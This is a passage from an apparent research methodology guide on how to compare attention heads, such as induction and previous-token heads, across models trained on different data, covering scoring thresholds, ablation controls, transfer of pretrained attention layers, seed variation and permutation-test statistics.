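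Xu's scores divide the attention on the target position by the attention on other positions. The published formula instead divides by the attention that a uniform head would give, which would limit the ratio to about 255 on a sequence of 256 tokens. But Xu reports ratios above 20,000, so the calculation evidently used the head's actual attention to other positions. If so, a head needs only about 16% of its attention on the target to pass Xu's induction threshold of 50. Şahin and colleagues required 80%, so the two studies' counts of induction heads are not comparable.

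The number of heads that pass can change a lot with the threshold. In Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Xu found three induction heads at a threshold of 50, six at 30 and eleven at 10. The researcher should choose several thresholds before looking at the results and report the count at each.

### Comparing models without matching head numbers

Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Head numbers within a layer are therefore arbitrary, so we can't infer anything about the data from head 3 doing induction in condition A but not in condition B.

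Xu trained the same eight-layer model on children's stories six times, each with a different seed. Some training sequences included a secret code that the model later had to recall. Xu used a method for finding heads whose output varies with the input. It picked out four first-layer heads in one run and heads in the last three layers in the other five. Ablating the four first-layer heads cut that run's accuracy from 84% to 15%.

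Removing the heads with the same four indices from a second run also lowered its accuracy, from 53% to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. However, the random control for the second run removed heads only from the last two layers, so it doesn't rule out that removing any four first-layer heads would have done as much harm.

A comparison between models should use a property of the whole model, such as the score of its strongest head or the number of heads above a threshold. These two measures can rank models differently. If one model has one head scoring 0.9 and another has three scoring 0.6, the first has the stronger head but the second has more heads above 0.5. Reporting both measures shows that the models divide the work differently among their heads.

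The final scores can also miss an effect of the data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models without the samples they estimated had most influenced a head. The head's score rose later or more slowly than when they removed the same number of random samples, but the models eventually reached similar scores.

### When the probe is unfamiliar

A model may have an induction head and still do badly on random repeated tokens, because they look nothing like its training data. The choice of probe can therefore matter a lot. In Xu's probe, a 256-token sequence contains a pair A B among random tokens and ends with a second A. Pythia 1B predicted B only about 4% of the time.

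*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a different copying test, in which the model saw five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. Pythia 1B predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time. The sequences were shorter than Xu's, contained whole words and gave the model five tokens to match, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. But a researcher who used only Xu's probe could have concluded that Pythia 1B can barely copy.

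Scores also depend on which tokens the test uses. On the same copying test, the smallest Pythia model scored 30.1% with the rarest of the four groups of words and 67.0% with the most common. If a token is common in one condition's training data and rare in another's, a shared probe favours the first condition.

Xu's own model of 51 million parameters did too poorly on the random-token test for the results to be useful. Xu attributes this to the model's size, but Aoyama and colleagues used repeated random tokens to find induction heads in models of about the same size. The narrow training data, mainly children's stories, is at least as likely an explanation.

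I recommend scoring every model on a common probe and on sequences from its own condition. The common probe should contain only tokens, positions and special markers that every model saw in training. On a model's own data, the current token may have several earlier matches, so the prefix-matching score needs a more general form. For each position i whose token has occurred before, let F(i) be the set of positions directly after the earlier occurrences. Then

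score = average over these i of the total attention from i to F(i)

baseline = average over these i of (number of positions in F(i)) / i

The baseline can be high. At the end of the Markov sequence 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1, four of the ten positions follow an earlier 1, so uniform attention scores 0.4. A head with a score of 0.5 would be barely above the baseline there, although the same score on a 50-token random string would be strong. One correction is

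adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which gives 0.17 for the Markov example.

If a model scores high on its own data but low on the common probe, it may have a head that works only on certain tokens, like the one Bietti and colleagues found after training with fixed triggers. Low scores on both are better evidence that no induction head formed than a low probe score alone. If a model with low scores on both still predicts the repeated tokens well, it must be copying in some other way, and sequences that separate position from content can help identify how.

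### Ablating heads

Zero ablation removes a head's whole output, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies between sequences. The difference matters if later layers rely on a constant that the head adds. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing this constant can shift the inputs to an MLP and disrupt neurons unrelated to the head's apparent role. Mean ablation keeps the constant, so a loss of accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information.

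A third option, resampling, replaces the head's output with its output on a different sequence. The choice of method can determine the result when a test disables most of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a small part of Pythia 410M active and then restored an extra set of connections. This raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when they resampled the rest of the model, 36 with mean ablation, and 0.1 with zero ablation. A comparison of training tasks should use the same method in every condition and check the main result with a second method.

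Removing any part of a model can make it perform worse, so the researcher also needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In a model of 124 million parameters, Xu removed the six heads that the search method ranked highest, and accuracy on the induction probe fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six random heads lowered it to 10.6%, so about a third of the first drop could be general damage. When Xu removed the six top-ranked heads one at a time, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points for each of the three induction heads and by at most one point for each of the three previous-token heads.

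Comparing the selected heads with one random set of heads isn't enough, especially in early layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested billion-parameter models on sequences such as days and months. In OLMo 1B, removing five selected first-layer heads lowered accuracy by about 81 points. Removing ten random sets of five from that layer, one set at a time, lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so most of the effect came from damaging the first layer rather than from removing those particular heads.

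In a small model, you can often test every control. If a layer has eight heads and two are candidates, there are only 15 ways to choose two of the other six. This control isn't available if a layer has only one head, which is a reason to include a few spare heads in the architecture.

Heads can beat the random control without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating random components of the same types. But ablating another task's circuit hurt almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method used to find the circuits. These circuits included many whole MLP blocks, so the result may not apply to small sets of heads, but it is a good reason to measure how an ablation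 affects unrelated predictions. After Xu removed the four secret-code heads, for example, the loss on ordinary stories rose only from 1.71 to 1.82.

The measure of damage can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning, measured by the gap between early and late loss. If an ablation makes ordinary prediction worse, context can make up for some of the damage later in the sequence, so the gap grows even though the model has got worse. For induction, it is safer to measure loss on repeated tokens directly, alongside loss on other tokens.

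### Replacing a head's attention with the ideal pattern

Ablation shows that a head matters without showing that the researcher has described it correctly. A stricter test replaces the head's attention with the pattern that the description predicts and leaves its OV circuit alone. If the description is right, the model should work about as well as before:

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with ideal pattern) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

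Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported this test on two-layer attention-only models in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. For the previous-token head, he made each position attend only to the one before it, which recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, the ideal pattern was attention to the first token and to tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, which recovered about 65%.

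Scherlis then included longer matches, in which the last two tokens have occurred together before, and recovered another 10 percentage points. For example, if ablating the head raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.40, the first ideal pattern would lower it to 2.14 and the second to 2.10. About a quarter of the head's benefit remains unexplained. Approximate matching may account for some of it, because Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that loosely matched several preceding tokens.

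The prefix-matching score cannot reveal this difference. If no token repeats within the random string, the longest match and the one-token match are always at the same position. A sequence such as C A B … D A E … C A separates the two matches. At the final A, a head that matches only the current token attends equally to B and E, while one that matches the last two tokens attends to B.

In his comment, Scherlis doesn't report how many models he tested or how much the percentages varied. The method is still well suited to comparing conditions, because the researcher can apply the same ideal patterns in each one. If the one-token pattern recovers 95% of the loss difference in one condition and 50% in another, the heads work differently even if their prefix-matching scores are equal.

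### The right pattern with an unexpected effect

A head can show the expected attention pattern but contribute little to the task. Xu tested this in a second preprint, using indirect object identification. The GPT-2 circuit for that task includes name-mover heads, which attend to the unrepeated name and copy it, and S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and help suppress it. Xu searched for heads with these patterns in three language models and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

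| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In Pythia 1B, the heads that look most suited to the task seem to contribute nothing to it, while the previous-token heads are essential. Ablating the previous-token heads caused an 82-point drop, which is unlikely to be general damage because the same ablation did not affect the model's accuracy on a task about comparing years.

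The 7-point gain is much weaker evidence. Removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the gain is only about one standard deviation above the control and doesn't show that the name-mover heads were harmful. They were useful when the S-Inhibition heads were also removed. Accuracy fell by 53 points when Xu ablated both groups, compared with 33 for the S-Inhibition heads alone.

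Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced the correct name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. With that smaller lead, the model might have made more errors on harder sentences. Reporting the difference between the two names' logits along with accuracy would reveal this effect.

Sometimes the selected heads do lower accuracy. In another task, Pythia 1B had to recall which city a person lived in. When Xu ablated the five heads that attended most to the correct city, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%. Ablating any of the five individually also improved accuracy, and four of them mainly attended to the first token. After Xu excluded heads that mainly attended to the first token and selected five others, ablating those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. But the same filter removed useful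 heads in OLMo 1B, so it can't replace testing heads individually.

### Different circuits with the same function

Automated methods can extract a circuit by removing connections between components one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the predictions by more than a set amount. Bayat Makou and colleagues show why it is risky to run such a method on two conditions and treat any difference between the circuits as a difference in mechanism.

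They extracted 75 circuits for their copying test, with three separate extractions for each of five word groups in each of five Pythia models. Four groups contained words of different frequencies, and the fifth was a mixed control. Circuits for the same group shared slightly more connections than circuits for different groups, so the models seemed to process rare and common words differently.

Functional tests did not support this. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuit improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the model's internal vector at the final position for a sequence from one group and inserted it into a sequence from another. In the four larger models, the prediction followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both sequences came from the same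 group. Each extraction had apparently found one of several sets of connections that would all have worked. Even repeated extractions for the same group in the largest model shared only 21% to 27% of their connections.

To check that the test could detect functional differences, they also built a case in which two mechanisms were known to exist. They trained ten small transformers with different seeds on a task with two rules. The model had to copy by induction after one cue, and ignore the context and use a memorised table after the other. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

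Before extracting any circuits, the researchers checked that the models used different components for the two rules. In six of the seven models, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers had the opposite effect. The full procedure then detected the difference in all six. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, where 1 means identical. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

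This control makes the main result much more convincing, but it tested an easy case. One rule depended on attention and the other on MLPs, so it doesn't show that the procedure could distinguish two attention circuits, such as a statistical induction head and an ordinary one.

The study also compared inputs to the same model, while a training-data contrast compares different models. Separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the researcher can't simply swap vectors between them. The researcher can still extract each model's circuit several times to see how much the method's results vary. If circuits from the two conditions differ no more than repeated extractions from one model, there is no sign of a data effect. If they differ more, this can count as a difference in mechanism only if the models also behave differently on common test sequences or under the same ablations.

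### When other heads make up for an ablation

A small drop after ablation doesn't always mean that a head was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that other heads can increase their contribution when an important head is ablated, which they call the Hydra effect. Two heads may also do the same job even before ablation, so that either is enough.

Ablating heads separately and then together can reveal both. For two groups of heads, A and B, let

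hidden effect = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

In Pythia 1B, ablating the name-mover heads alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 points, 27 more than the net drop of 26 from the separate ablations. In the model that learned secret codes, the drops from ablating the four heads one at a time added up to 37 points, compared with 69 when Xu ablated them together.

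The researcher can check whether a backup head becomes more active after an ablation by comparing its direct logit attribution before and after. The researcher can also record the outputs of later heads in the intact model and hold them at those values during the ablation. If the model then does worse than after an ordinary ablation, the later heads had been compensating.

The problem is simpler in the two-layer attention-only models used in many contrasts. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so ablating one second-layer head doesn't change the output of the others. If ablating an induction head in such a model has little effect, the other heads' normal outputs were already sufficient. But ablating a first-layer head can change the output of second-layer heads, because they read from it.

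Backups can also make two conditions look different when they aren't. If one data set produces a single induction head and another produces four, ablating the strongest head will probably do much more damage in the first model, even if both rely entirely on induction to copy. The researcher should also ablate all the heads above the chosen threshold together in each model and compare the results with those from ablating random sets of the same size.

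## Moving trained attention layers to a new task

Head scores can only find attention patterns that a researcher has thought to measure. Another way to compare training tasks needs no list of patterns. The researcher trains the same architecture on several synthetic tasks (pretraining), copies some of the trained weights into a fresh network, and trains that network on a new task (fine-tuning). For one pair of tasks,

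benefit = accuracy with copied attention layers − accuracy from a random start

with both accuracies measured after the same amount of fine-tuning. If attention layers from task A help with the new task and those from task B don't, the two tasks left something different in the attention layers.

### Brackets, stacks and copied strings

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, used transformers with MLPs, two layers, four heads per layer and a width of 16. Their pretraining tasks included:

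- **Nested brackets**, such as ( [ { } ] ), with 4, 8 or 16 types of bracket.
- **Crossing brackets**, such as ( [ { ] ) }, in which brackets close in any order.
- **Stack operations**, in which the model reads a series of additions and removals and lists what is left, latest item first.
- **Copying** a string.
- **Set**, which means copying a string without its duplicates.
- **A cellular automaton**, a row of 0s and 1s that changes by a fixed rule.

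They then fine-tuned all the weights on each new task for 10,000 steps. One task was item-label recall with 30 pairs, which requires an induction circuit. The others included adding five-digit numbers, adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, and sorting ten numbers. The table gives average accuracy over 10 seeds.

| New task | Random start | Pretraining task | Whole model | Attention only | MLPs only |
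|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | Nested brackets (4 types) | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Recall | 11.3% | Copying | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Recall | 11.3% | Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Recall | 11.3% | Set | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Addition | 59.1% | Nested brackets (16 types) | 87.8% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Addition | 59.1% | Set | 53.4% | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| Reversed addition | 76.4% | Cellular automaton | 91.1% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
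| Sorting | 82.7% | Nested brackets (8 types) | 98.7% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | Set | 93.5% | 98.1% | 73.5% |

Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the benefits of pretraining often lie in one component, usually the attention layers. This fits the results for copying, stack operations and set. For example, moving the whole copying model reduced sorting accuracy to 19.9%, while moving only its attention layers raised it to 91.3%. But the conclusion doesn't fit the pretraining tasks that gave the best whole-model results, which were nested brackets for recall, addition and sorting, and the automaton for reversed addition. In these four cases, moving only the attention layers or only the MLPs didn't help.

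The embeddings may explain part of the difference between attention-only and whole-model transfer, because attention-only transfer replaces both the MLPs and the embeddings with random weights. In whole-model transfer, every token started with the same averaged embedding whenever the two tasks had different vocabularies, and this may have held back the copying model rather than its MLPs. For nested brackets, the attention layers may have depended on the position embeddings they were trained with. Testing these explanations separately would require two more conditions, one that transfers the attention layers with the embeddings and one that transfers them with the MLPs.

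The researchers also combined the set model's attention layers with the automaton model's MLPs. This combination reached 82.9% accuracy on reversed addition, compared with 54.4% for the set model's attention layers alone. They take this as evidence that useful parts from different models can work together. However, random initialization gives 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the added MLPs may only have offset the harm done by the attention layers.

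### Weight scale and easier training

If the copied layers help after 10,000 steps, they could contain a useful mechanism or make training easier, for example by shortening the plateau before an induction head forms. The recall results for set suggest an abrupt change of this kind, because their average of 88.9% and standard deviation of 27.1 points are about what nine runs at 97.5% and one at 12% would give. Training the random-start model for longer would show whether it catches up.

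Pretraining also changes the size of the weights, which can affect how well a network learns. To test this explanation, Shinnick and colleagues randomly rearranged the pretrained weights within each layer. This keeps the same set of values but destroys any mechanism they encode. The share of the benefit that survives is

share kept = (shuffled − random start) / (intact − random start)

| New task | Intact weights | Shuffled weights | Random start | Share kept |
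|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7% |
| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 90.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% | 47% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 72% |

For recall and addition, almost all of the benefit comes from the arrangement of the weights. For sorting, most of the benefit remains after the weights are shuffled, so the sorting result is weak evidence about attention heads. The figure for reversed addition is too noisy to interpret. Only the recall row shows the effect of transferring attention layers alone, since the other three rows are for whole-model transfer.

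Adding random noise to the weights is a less useful control. At the highest noise level, sorting accuracy fell to 37.9%, far below the accuracy from a random start, so the noise did harm beyond removing what the model had learned.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, added a control that shuffles the data instead. For each new task, they pretrained models on shuffled sequences from the best pretraining task. These models did no better than randomly initialized ones on recall, addition or sorting. The paper repeats the 2025 accuracies for its small-model experiments, so it extends the earlier work but doesn't independently replicate it.

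In the two controls for sorting, shuffled weights from a model trained on brackets still helped, but training on shuffled sequences did not. The useful weight scale therefore came from learning structured data. Two pretraining tasks could help with sorting by different amounts because they produce different weight scales, even if neither produces a useful head.

### From useful layers to particular heads

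Jiang and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible. They measured how widely each head spread its attention using its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the attention on position i. After pretraining on stack operations and fine-tuning on recall, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, equivalent to equal attention on about two positions. The other three were near 3.0, or about 20 positions. Moving only the three most focused heads worked at least as well as moving all the attention layers, while moving the three least focused heads gave no clear benefit.

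To test whether any focused head would help, Jiang and colleagues trained a model from a random start with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. It did much worse than the model with pretrained heads, so where the heads attend matters as well as how narrowly they attend.

Entropy still doesn't identify the heads, because a previous-token head, an induction head and a head that attends only to an attention sink can all have low entropy. The useful heads may not be induction heads. Recall needs an induction circuit and copying can produce one, but Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers from a model trained to reverse strings also raised recall to 98.6%. When reversing 1 2 3 in the sequence 1 2 3 | 3 2 1, the token needed after the second 3 is 2, which came before the first 3, but an induction head would predict the separator, which came after it.

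A previous-token head could help in both tasks. It could store at the first 3 the information that 2 came before it, and a second-layer head could attend to that 3 and copy the stored token. This is only a hypothesis, and the result for the union task counts against any simple account based on copying. In that task, the model merges two strings in their original order and leaves out duplicates, which also seems to require copying forwards, yet its attention layers gave only 11.7% on recall. To test the hypothesis, a researcher could score each pretrained model for previous-token heads, move only those heads, and see whether the benefit remains.

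Even when copied heads help, fine-tuning may change what they do. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tests whether a model keeps using the same heads. The researchers pretrained a language model on crossing brackets and selected half of its attention heads by pruning the rest. They then trained the full model on natural language and found that the selected heads worked better than the other half or a random selection. This is good evidence of reuse, although the full model did better still and the heads that mattered most for word forms seemed to lie outside the selected half.

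### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, began with a specific circuit, so they could check whether that circuit transferred. In their tasks, the model reads a list of inputs and then writes out a running result, updating it with one input at a time:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the parity task, for example, the result is 0 if the sum so far is even and 1 if it is odd. For the inputs 1 0 1 1, the model should produce

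1 0 1 1 [end of input] 1 1 0 1

Suppose the model has just written the second result, which is at position 7. It finds the third result as follows:

1. The first-layer head attends to the end-of-input token and copies its position, 5.
2. The first MLP calculates which input comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second-layer head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
4. The second MLP combines this input with the last result. That result is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream. Here 1 + 1 is even, and the model writes 0.

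Cabannes and colleagues call the attention pattern across both layers an iteration head. It finds inputs by position, and the attention barely changed when the input symbols did, so a prefix-matching score would not detect it. The pattern appeared in two-layer models with one head per layer. Forcing attention to follow the ideal pattern left accuracy perfect, while removing attention to either target reduced accuracy almost to chance.

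Whether the head forms depends on the model's width, the sequence length and the task. The first-layer pattern formed almost every time, except when all the training sequences were very short. The second-layer pattern was less reliable, especially in narrow models, probably because they performed the subtraction in step 2 poorly. One model avoided this problem by combining neighbouring inputs in its first layer, so the second layer only had to attend to every other position. The researchers ran each combination of width and length once, so some of the variation could come from the seed.

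The choice of task matters because some tasks can be solved in more ways than others. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so a model can also add them up and check whether the total is even. Cabannes and colleagues compared parity with a task that multiplies the previous result by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Order matters in this task, which rules out many alternative solutions. Models learned it faster than parity, and iteration heads formed more consistently.

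This difference made the order-dependent task useful for pretraining. Cabannes and colleagues trained models on it for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then switched to parity. On average over 100 runs, these models learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on parity. The second-layer attention score showed that the iteration head was present before the switch and still in use afterwards.

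Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the attention layers were reusable. The researchers trained a model to copy its inputs, then retrained only its second MLP on parity, and it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. Since the attention weights could not change, the patterns learned for copying must have been good enough for parity. In the procedural-data experiments, every weight could change during fine-tuning. A stricter test would be to freeze the transferred attention layers in those experiments, with frozen random and frozen shuffled layers as controls.

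### Tasks in a sweep differ in many ways

A transfer experiment with many pretraining tasks does not isolate a property of the data as a matched pair does. The pretraining tasks used by Shinnick and colleagues also differed in these settings:

| Setting | Nested brackets | Copying, set and stack | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 128 tokens | Inputs of up to 20 tokens, starting with the shortest | 60 steps of a 100-cell row |
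| Vocabulary | 8, 16 or 32 tokens | 102 or 103 tokens | Rows of 0s and 1s, with no token embeddings |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.000002 |
| Loss | Every token | Output tokens only | The next row |

Vocabulary size and the amount of pretraining each affect transfer. Jiang and colleagues varied the vocabulary size of three tasks and found that 25 or 50 symbols gave worse results on later natural-language training than about 100. For set and union, transfer to language was best at an intermediate pretraining loss, while for sorting it kept improving as the loss fell. A ranking of pretraining tasks could therefore depend on when the researcher stops pretraining.

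Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, made a much closer comparison. They gave models identical sequences of additions and removals, but each removal took out the newest item in the stack task and the oldest in the queue task. After A, B and C are added and one item is removed, the stack contains B and A, listed from the top, while the queue contains B and C, listed from the front. A third version used the stack rule but listed the remaining items in random order.

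The models were then trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned to answer questions that require several linked facts. On the MuSiQue benchmark, stack pretraining raised the average score of a 135-million-parameter model from 38.1 to 42.0, across three pretraining runs each fine-tuned with three seeds. The score measures how closely the words in an answer match the correct one. Queue pretraining did worse than no pretraining. The random-order version kept much of the benefit, so tracking the stack seems to matter more than listing it in order.

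The stack and queue tasks still differ in difficulty. The items left in a queue are always the most recent additions, so the model only has to track how many remain, whereas in a stack it has to match each removal with a particular addition. Whole models were also transferred in this comparison, so it doesn't show that the benefit came from attention. In separate tests on a synthetic task that requires following up to four links, shuffled weights and random weights of the same scale helped somewhat, but much less than the intact weights.

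Stack training helped most when it came before training on ordinary text, and the advantage lasted through billions of further tokens. Stack training after the ordinary text gave no benefit, even at the best of three learning rates. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that a task produces no useful heads, because the model may have been trained on the tasks in the wrong order.

### Transfer to language and code

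Which component helps most also depends on the later task. Jiang and colleagues moved parts of pretrained models into larger networks, then trained those networks on ordinary data. Attention layers helped most with Java code, and MLPs helped most with natural language. On web text, transferring the whole model let the new one reach the usual loss with 55% of the usual data. Transferring only the MLPs reduced this to 42%, a larger benefit that moving only attention layers would have missed.

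Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They pretrained on grids of cells that change according to the output of a small random neural network. Each sequence uses a new network, so the model has to work out the rule from earlier grids. They found that attention layers accounted for most of the benefit in later training on text and code, and suggest that MLPs help only when the pretraining data is similar enough to the later data. The two studies used different pretraining data and models, so both results could be correct, with the benefit coming from MLPs in one setting and from attention in the other.

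## How many runs to train, with a complete contrast worked through

A difference between two models is evidence of a data effect only if it is larger than the differences the seed alone produces. So the number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much the heads vary between models trained on the same data.

### What changes from seed to seed

Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured this variation in 26 configurations of small language models, some of them two-layer and attention-only (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026). They trained 24 configurations 50 times each and the two largest five times each, using a different seed every time.

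For each head in one model, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another model. They compared the heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns with identical proportions. The stability of a head h is then

stability(h) = average, over the other models, of the similarity between h and its best match

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, made heads more stable in every attention-only configuration and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

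These scores can make heads look more alike than they are. Attention weights are never negative, and at the first position every head can attend only to that position, so even unrelated heads have some similarity. A head can also score well just because all the heads in its layer look alike. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers differ most from one another, which may explain part of the drop in stability there. Two heads in one model can also have the same best match in another, so the score doesn't show whether both models have the same number of induction heads.

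The number of induction heads varies between runs. Of four runs of the two-layer attention-only model that Wang and colleagues studied, two formed one previous-token head and one induction head, and two formed two of each. If those proportions are typical, two models trained on the same data would have different numbers of induction heads half the time.

Across seeds, heads seem to vary less in when they form than in where. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine seeds each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. It grew along almost the same curve in different seeds of the same model, with an average correlation of 0.99. But in the smallest model, the previous-token heads tended to form in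 layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

The agreement on timing is less exact than the correlation suggests. Each early checkpoint comes at roughly twice the step number of the one before, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would both first appear at step 1,000. Trott also measured only attention, so the heads may contribute differently to predictions.

Even models with one head per layer can solve the same task in different ways. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models of this kind to close nested brackets in the right order. The second-layer head usually attended to the matching opening bracket. On the harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point. A model trained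 with one additional seed reached similar accuracy, but its first-layer head had specialised instead.

The same thing happened when Sharma and colleagues trained a model from each of four seeds to match a verb to its subject. All four models reached over 99% accuracy. Blocking the second-layer connection from the verb to the subject reduced three to chance accuracy, but the fourth also used its first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked both. Someone who tested only the second layer would have concluded that the fourth model didn't depend on attention to the subject.

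The starting weights can determine which circuit forms. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on a task that requires induction. Any two of the three heads can form the circuit. They varied how strongly the second head initially matched tokens copied by the first, and how strongly the third initially matched tokens copied by the second.

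The circuit in layers two and three tended to form when its matching step started strong. But the circuit in layers one and two formed only when both matching steps started strong, although it uses only one of them. Musat and colleagues suggest that this is because the circuits compete. A strong start for the circuit in layers two and three holds back the one in layers one and three, which lets the one in layers one and two form. Some boundaries between outcomes were sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could change which circuit formed.

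There is also evidence that models trained from different seeds have a similar overall organisation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the heads of a small language model respond to different kinds of tokens, and the maps for several seeds have much the same shape. This is compatible with the differences above, because models can be organised similarly even if a different head does the same job in each. Researchers comparing tasks should therefore search every layer for the predicted head and be cautious about small differences in the number of heads.

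### The trained model is the unit of analysis

A researcher who trains one model per condition can still collect thousands of measurements across heads, prompts and checkpoints. Within each condition, these measurements all depend on the same starting weights and training run, so they are not independent replications. If that run happened to form an unusual circuit, the measurements on every prompt will reflect it.

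Suppose a researcher trains R models in a condition and measures each one on P prompts. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between models and σ_prompt the standard deviation between prompts within a model. The variance of the overall average is approximately

variance = σ_run² / R + σ_prompt² / (R × P)

More prompts reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.2, one model measured on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.20. Five models measured on 100 prompts each give 0.09, with half as many measurements.

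Heads within a model are not independent either, because they affect each other's training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the head that was second to form in the full model was the third slowest of the eight when it had to learn alone. Eight induction heads found in one model therefore count as one result.

Checkpoints raise the same problem. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how a 14-million-parameter Pythia model distinguishes the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Ablating two heads in layer 3 impaired this ability more than ablating two control heads in the same layer. A regression across the model's checkpoints gave p < 0.001 for the difference. Since all the checkpoints came from one run, the p-value is not evidence that another seed would give the same result. To address this, they repeated on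 nine other seeds their analysis of how the ability develops, but their main ablation results come from the original run.

Resampling the prompts tests whether the circuit-extraction method gives a consistent answer for one model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends extracting a circuit at least 100 times from resampled data and tentatively suggests that the circuits should overlap by more than 0.8 on average, where 1 means identical. A comparison of training data also needs several models per condition, with the measurements from each model combined into one number before any statistical test.

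### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the strongest induction head scores higher in all five models of condition A than in any of the five models of condition B. If the data made no difference, every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are 252 ways, and only two separate the high scores completely from the low ones, one in each direction. A two-sided permutation test therefore gives

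p = 2/252 ≈ 0.0079

Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the Bonferroni correction counts a comparison as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Five runs per condition just meet this threshold when the separation is complete. Four runs are too few, because the smallest p-value they can give is 2/70, or 0.029.

| Runs per condition | Smallest possible p-value | Passes for six comparisons? | If no run has the head, it could still form in up to |
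|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | No | 63% of runs |
| 4 | 0.029 | No | 53% |
| 5 | 0.0079 | Yes | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | Yes | 26% |
| 20 | Below 0.00001 | Yes | 14% |

The last column comes from a separate calculation. If a head forms in a proportion q of runs, the probability that it is absent from all n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

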